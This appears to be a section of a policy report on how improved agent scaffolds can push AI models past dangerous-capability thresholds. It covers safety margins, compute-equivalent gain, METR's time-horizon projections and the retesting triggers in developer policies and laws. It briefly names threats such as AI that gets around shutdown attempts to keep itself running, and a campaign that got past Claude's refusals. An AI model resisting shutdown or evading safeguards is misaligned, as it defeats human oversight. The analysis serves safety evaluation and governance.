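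Even with a clear line, the gains reported so far don't show how large the margin should be. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer considers a score of 60% on a network-attack test dangerous, and its new model scores 35%. The developer could subtract a gain measured on another model from 60% and add protections at the resulting score.

| Same-model gain used as the margin | Size | Score at which protections start | Is a model at 35% below it? |
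|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code against a plain loop | About 0 points | 60% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's refinement loop | 23 points | 37% | Yes, narrowly |
| GPT-6 Astra, two harnesses at maximum effort | 36 points | 24% | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, two harnesses at low effort | 80 points | –20% | No, and neither is any other model |

With the largest gain, the developer would have to protect a model that failed every task. With the smallest, it has no margin. (The first row converts METR's finding of no detectable difference in time horizon into points, which is only a rough equivalence.)

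The gains differ largely because the first scaffolds differed in quality. Astra's low score came from software that discarded its reasoning, a fault a careful tester would look for and fix. Poetiq started from a model with no scaffold. METR compared two reasonably good scaffolds and found no gain. Davidson and colleagues suspect that each further enhancement for the same task adds less than the last, but they had too little data to check. A developer that has already tried several strong and different scaffolds can therefore defend a much smaller margin than one that ran a single plain loop. It should also base its estimate on similar tasks, but there are few good comparisons of scaffolds on the same model for dangerous tasks.

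Testers can measure some of the later improvement before release. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues distinguish searching within a fixed scaffold from changing the scaffold. Suppose a model in one scaffold can reach a quality of at most 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its first draft scores 0.5. Further revisions can add at most 0.2 in total, so the gains must shrink toward zero. But a new tool might raise the limit to 0.9, and large gains could start again without any change to the model. A tester can find a fixed scaffold's limit by adding attempts and rounds until the score levels off. The margin then only has to cover new tools, new information and better ways of organizing the work.

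The distinction is useful, but the theory behind it is untested. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a new scaffold can raise the limit and that the model's weights set a final limit. They describe an experiment that would test this by holding the model fixed and adding capabilities to the scaffold one at a time, but they haven't run it.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested how much repeated revision helps, using two Claude models on 55 real software bugs. In one version, the agent learned after each round which tests still failed. Sonnet, the stronger model, left 113 of 275 runs unsolved after its first attempt and 49 after two more rounds. Haiku went from 194 unsolved to 158. The researchers emphasize that most runs never changed after the first attempt, but for Sonnet this is mostly because it had already solved the bug. The same loop helped the stronger model far more, so a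 developer can't assume that scores will level off at the same point for a model's successor.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a biology test and ten points on a hacking test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues chose training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a common unit. An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model trained with compute C′ reaches the same score without it, the CEG is C′/C.

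One of their examples concerns software that picks the best of many answers to a math problem. Training it on human ratings of each reasoning step, instead of on final answers alone, raised the score by about 8 percentage points. A model trained with roughly 200 times as much compute had scored 20 points higher than the smaller one. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, the gain is:

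CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing among answers, and better fine-tuning data. Most enhancements had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, though some enhancements made the model 100 times more expensive to run.

This unit allows scaffolds to be compared with the other changes that lead developers to retest. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would run a full new assessment once a model's performance had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in training compute. A typical enhancement in the survey was worth more than that. The comparison is loose because a CEG is usually measured on one kind of task, while Anthropic planned to track performance across several. The policy links to Davidson and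 colleagues' survey, but it measured progress in elicitation by elapsed time because Anthropic had no metric for the improvements themselves.

For agents, the measure is much less reliable. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a scaffold called LATS was worth more than 10 times the training compute on one programming benchmark. On another benchmark, LATS scored 39 points above a ReAct agent. GPT-4 scored 15 points above GPT-3.5, which had probably used about a tenth of the training compute, so the same kind of calculation makes LATS worth 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the training compute. A developer that set its margin at 10 times the compute would make very different decisions from one that set it at 400 times.

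A deeper problem is that no amount of training lets a bare model browse the web or run code, so asking how much training would equal a browser makes no sense. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent designs instead, but there was little data for that in 2023. They ran no experiments of their own, and they note that researchers may choose benchmarks that favor their own methods. A large CEG can also simply mean that extra training does little to improve scores on the benchmark.

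### Projecting the trend forward

For agents, a more practical unit is months of progress. In November 2025, METR used its time-horizon trend to judge whether OpenAI's models might become dangerous in the following six months. It looked at two threats: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire computers and money and keep itself running despite attempts to shut it down.

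METR first measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR then estimated how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. It resampled its data many times, and each sample gave a growth rate and a starting horizon for the new model. METR dated the starting horizon 60 days back, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally, and extended the trend from there. For each future date it took the 97.5th percentile of the samples, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

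METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours. At that level, an agent would still fail at least half the time on software projects that take an expert more than 20 hours, and agents tend to do worse on real work than on benchmarks. METR concluded that both threats were unlikely within the six months unless the trend broke.

METR's projection was made for new models, but it also leaves room for better scaffolds around the current one. A scaffold alone would have to multiply GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by about 5 to reach the projected figure and by more than 7 to reach 20 hours. The two other scaffolds METR tried both seemed to do worse than its own. With Codex, OpenAI's product, the estimated horizon was below one hour, although METR couldn't run it on exactly the same tasks. An evaluator that had used only Codex might have measured about a third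 of the horizon METR found, but even that underestimate would have been smaller than the margin.

The trend also includes some past progress in scaffolds, because METR measured each model with the scaffolds it had at the time, but it may not account for a sudden advance. On the ARC benchmarks, outside scaffolds sometimes brought a capability forward by about half a year, which is roughly as far ahead as METR looked. If such an advance coincided with a strong new model, capabilities could exceed the projection.

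Later events suggest the projection wasn't overly cautious. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was already at the edge of what METR's tasks can measure, so at least one model had probably passed 13 hours 25 minutes by about the date METR had projected for OpenAI. The projection covered only OpenAI's models and assumed no break in the trend, so this doesn't refute it, but a developer that used the figure as a general limit would have been wrong within months. The method also needs a long series of comparable scores, which biology tests don't have.

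Anthropic tried what it called informal forecasts. Under version 2.2, each full assessment had to estimate how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve before the next round, and how the model would then do on the same tasks. Anthropic hoped to make these estimates reliable enough to support decisions about risk. If it had published them, anyone could have compared them with what customers later achieved.

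### What sets off a new test

A developer can use a smaller margin if it retests the model when scaffolds improve. METR's survey of safety policies quotes companies' triggers for retesting, along with the rules in European and Californian law. The table adds the policy that replaced Anthropic's version 2.2.

| Policy or law | What leads to a new assessment | Would a customer's new scaffold do so? |
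|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Performance equivalent to four times the compute, or six months of new elicitation methods | Not directly, but it counts toward the six months |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | A Risk Report every three to six months | Not directly, but the next report can cover it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold | No, unless OpenAI builds something similar |
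| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | First outside release, then later versions with material gains | Probably not |
| Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework | A check at least every six months, including progress in fine-tuning and tools | Not directly, but the check should cover it |
| EU Code of Practice | Trigger points set by the developer, serious incidents, or reason to doubt the earlier justification | Yes, if the result is serious and the developer knows about it |
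| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | No |

OpenAI's list of covered deployments includes any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, even one that it uses only internally. OpenAI would therefore have to assess a much better hacking agent that it built around a model it already sells. The list wouldn't clearly cover the same agent if a customer built it, because OpenAI would have deployed nothing new. Yet the customer's agent could be more dangerous, since OpenAI would have less control over who used it.

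Google DeepMind reassesses later versions of a model when their performance improves materially, until it retires the model or releases a more capable one. Reassessment therefore ends just when attackers may start to prefer the older model.

The main advantage of testing every six months is that it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a particular scaffold, but it can be slow. If a customer published a better scaffold the day after a test, Anthropic's version 2.2 allowed six months before the next full assessment and about another month to finish it. That is longer than outside scaffolds kept their lead over newer models on the ARC benchmarks, so by the time Anthropic learned what a customer's agent did with an old model, its newest model might already have been able to do the same thing unaided.

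Version 3.4 may shorten the wait to three months. Anthropic says its Risk Reports describe the safety of its models at the time of publication, so each report should take account of any strong customer result since the last one. But Anthropic could write a report without rerunning its dangerous-capability tests in the customer's scaffold. Microsoft's check is more specific because it is partly meant to track progress in tools. It begins with a preliminary screen, though, and only models that show frontier capabilities there get a deeper assessment, so a weak scaffold in the screen could keep a capable model from getting one.

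The EU Code comes closest to covering a customer's scaffold directly. A signatory has to monitor its model after release and update its report to regulators if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its safety justification. A well-documented result from a security firm could provide those grounds. A signatory also has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. But the routine checks between full assessments don't have to meet the Code's standard for elicitation, so a developer could run them in an old scaffold, see no change and have no reason to look further.

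SB 53 doesn't require a new assessment when only the customer's software changes. But it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, although it's unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promised in its framework to retest when scaffolds improve, the law might therefore help enforce that promise.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that companies tie reassessment to training, so nobody examines a scaffold that changes between assessments. Their claim is largely right about Google DeepMind, partly right about OpenAI, and less accurate about Anthropic, whose six-month rule explicitly covered agent scaffolding and existing models. Anthropic had also replaced that rule months before their paper appeared. Microsoft's check doesn't depend on training either.

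Their remedy is to audit changes to the scaffold as well as to the model. A developer can do this with its own agents by comparing their instruction and tool-list files between versions. It mostly can't see its customers' files, only the requests their scaffolds send. Some changes also happen in the middle of a run, without anyone releasing a new scaffold. In one of their examples, an agent writes a small script to isolate an unreliable test and then uses it as a tool in every later round.

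### Applying safeguards without proof

A developer can also stop trying to show that a model is below a threshold and protect it as though it were above. Version 2.2 made this Anthropic's default. Anthropic acknowledged that there might be a long period in which it couldn't rule out the danger from a model that wasn't demonstrably close to a threshold.

OpenAI has made several precautionary classifications. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm, and it did the same for GPT-5 a few weeks later. In February 2026, six months after placing GPT-5 below High for cyber, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber as a precaution. In early August it said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and by the start of September it had rated the model Critical.

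The classification let OpenAI release ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex with safeguards while the evidence was still uncertain. Astra's provisional status, by contrast, lasted less than a month, until expert-led tests found attacks that met the threshold. Because the Critical level also covers development, the uncertainty held up work on Astra in August. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the model would have run with weaker protections in the meantime.

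Precaution has an advantage over every kind of margin in dealing with later scaffolds. Once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, a customer who gets more out of the model doesn't overturn the decision to apply them. The safeguards may still fail, as Claude's refusals did in the 2025 espionage campaign. The same problem also arises at the next threshold. When Anthropic upgraded a model's protections under version 2.2, it had to confirm that the model didn't need the level above, which meant eliciting its capabilities against a harder standard.

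Precaution also hinders legitimate customers. Security firms need a model to find and exploit flaws, and safeguards against attackers can block the same requests. A developer that applied safeguards to every model whose danger it couldn't rule out would end up restricting nearly all of them, because no test rules out every future scaffold. In practice, developers decide how much doubt calls for precaution. OpenAI took the precaution for GPT-5 in biology but not in cyber, and Anthropic didn't take it for Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons, although it admitted some uncertainty. A precautionary policy is stricter when less doubt triggers it, and none of these companies has published a figure for how much doubt is enough.

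### Asking outsiders to do better

A developer can ask outsiders to test what they can achieve with a model instead of guessing. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. It received early versions of the model on November 4 and 7. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected the second version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. Two days later it sent OpenAI a preliminary report. Few teams could build and tune a new scaffold on that schedule, so an evaluator has to rely mostly on the ones it already has.

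METR also depended on OpenAI for information it couldn't check. It asked for assurances, including that OpenAI had shared any internal tools or elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically. Asking this is sensible for any evaluator, because the answer may reveal a better scaffold without weeks of work. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

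Prize contests bring in many more people and give them more time. In ARC Prize, entrants build their scaffolds on public tasks, and a neutral party runs the final test on hidden puzzles. A developer could do the same with hidden hacking tasks and pay for the scaffold that raised the score most. Anthropic already pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's refusals, and wants its internal team to become better at finding them than all the participants in its bounty program combined. It could set the same target for building scaffolds.

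A contest in dangerous capabilities is riskier than one in puzzles. Entrants would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and the winning scaffold would help anyone who obtained it cause more harm. The organizers could screen entrants and keep the scaffolds secret, but both would reduce the number of entrants. A firm like XBOW would also have to value the prize more than keeping its agent private. In biology, where checking an answer takes laboratory work, a contest might mostly reward plans that look convincing.

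Customers' reports cost the developer nothing and can arrive as quickly as XBOW's did for GPT-5, but like XBOW's, they rarely allow a direct comparison with the developer's tests. Under version 2.2, Anthropic was supposed to consider findings from partners and outside evaluations in its next full assessment. A developer could make these findings more useful by publishing a set of harmless test tasks, its own score on them, and a description of the scaffold it used, so that customers could run the same tasks.

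A developer won't get reports from attackers, but it can watch for them if it runs the model on its own servers. Davidson and colleagues suggest monitoring what customers send and receive, and limiting the features or number of requests for anyone building something dangerous. They think this could reduce the need for both large margins and exhaustive elicitation. Anthropic's discovery of the espionage campaign shows that monitoring can work, although it came after a handful of successful break-ins. Developers can't monitor the use of models whose weights are public.

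Outsiders can't easily tell whether a customer's result has ever led a developer to raise the rating of a model already on sale. The increases in OpenAI's cyber ratings came with new models, from GPT-5.3-Codex to the GPT-5.6 family and Astra, so they aren't examples. A developer that changed its mind about an older model could tighten the model's filters or retire it without explaining why. Under the EU Code, the developer would have to record the change in its Model Report, but that report goes to the EU's AI Office and the public may never see it.
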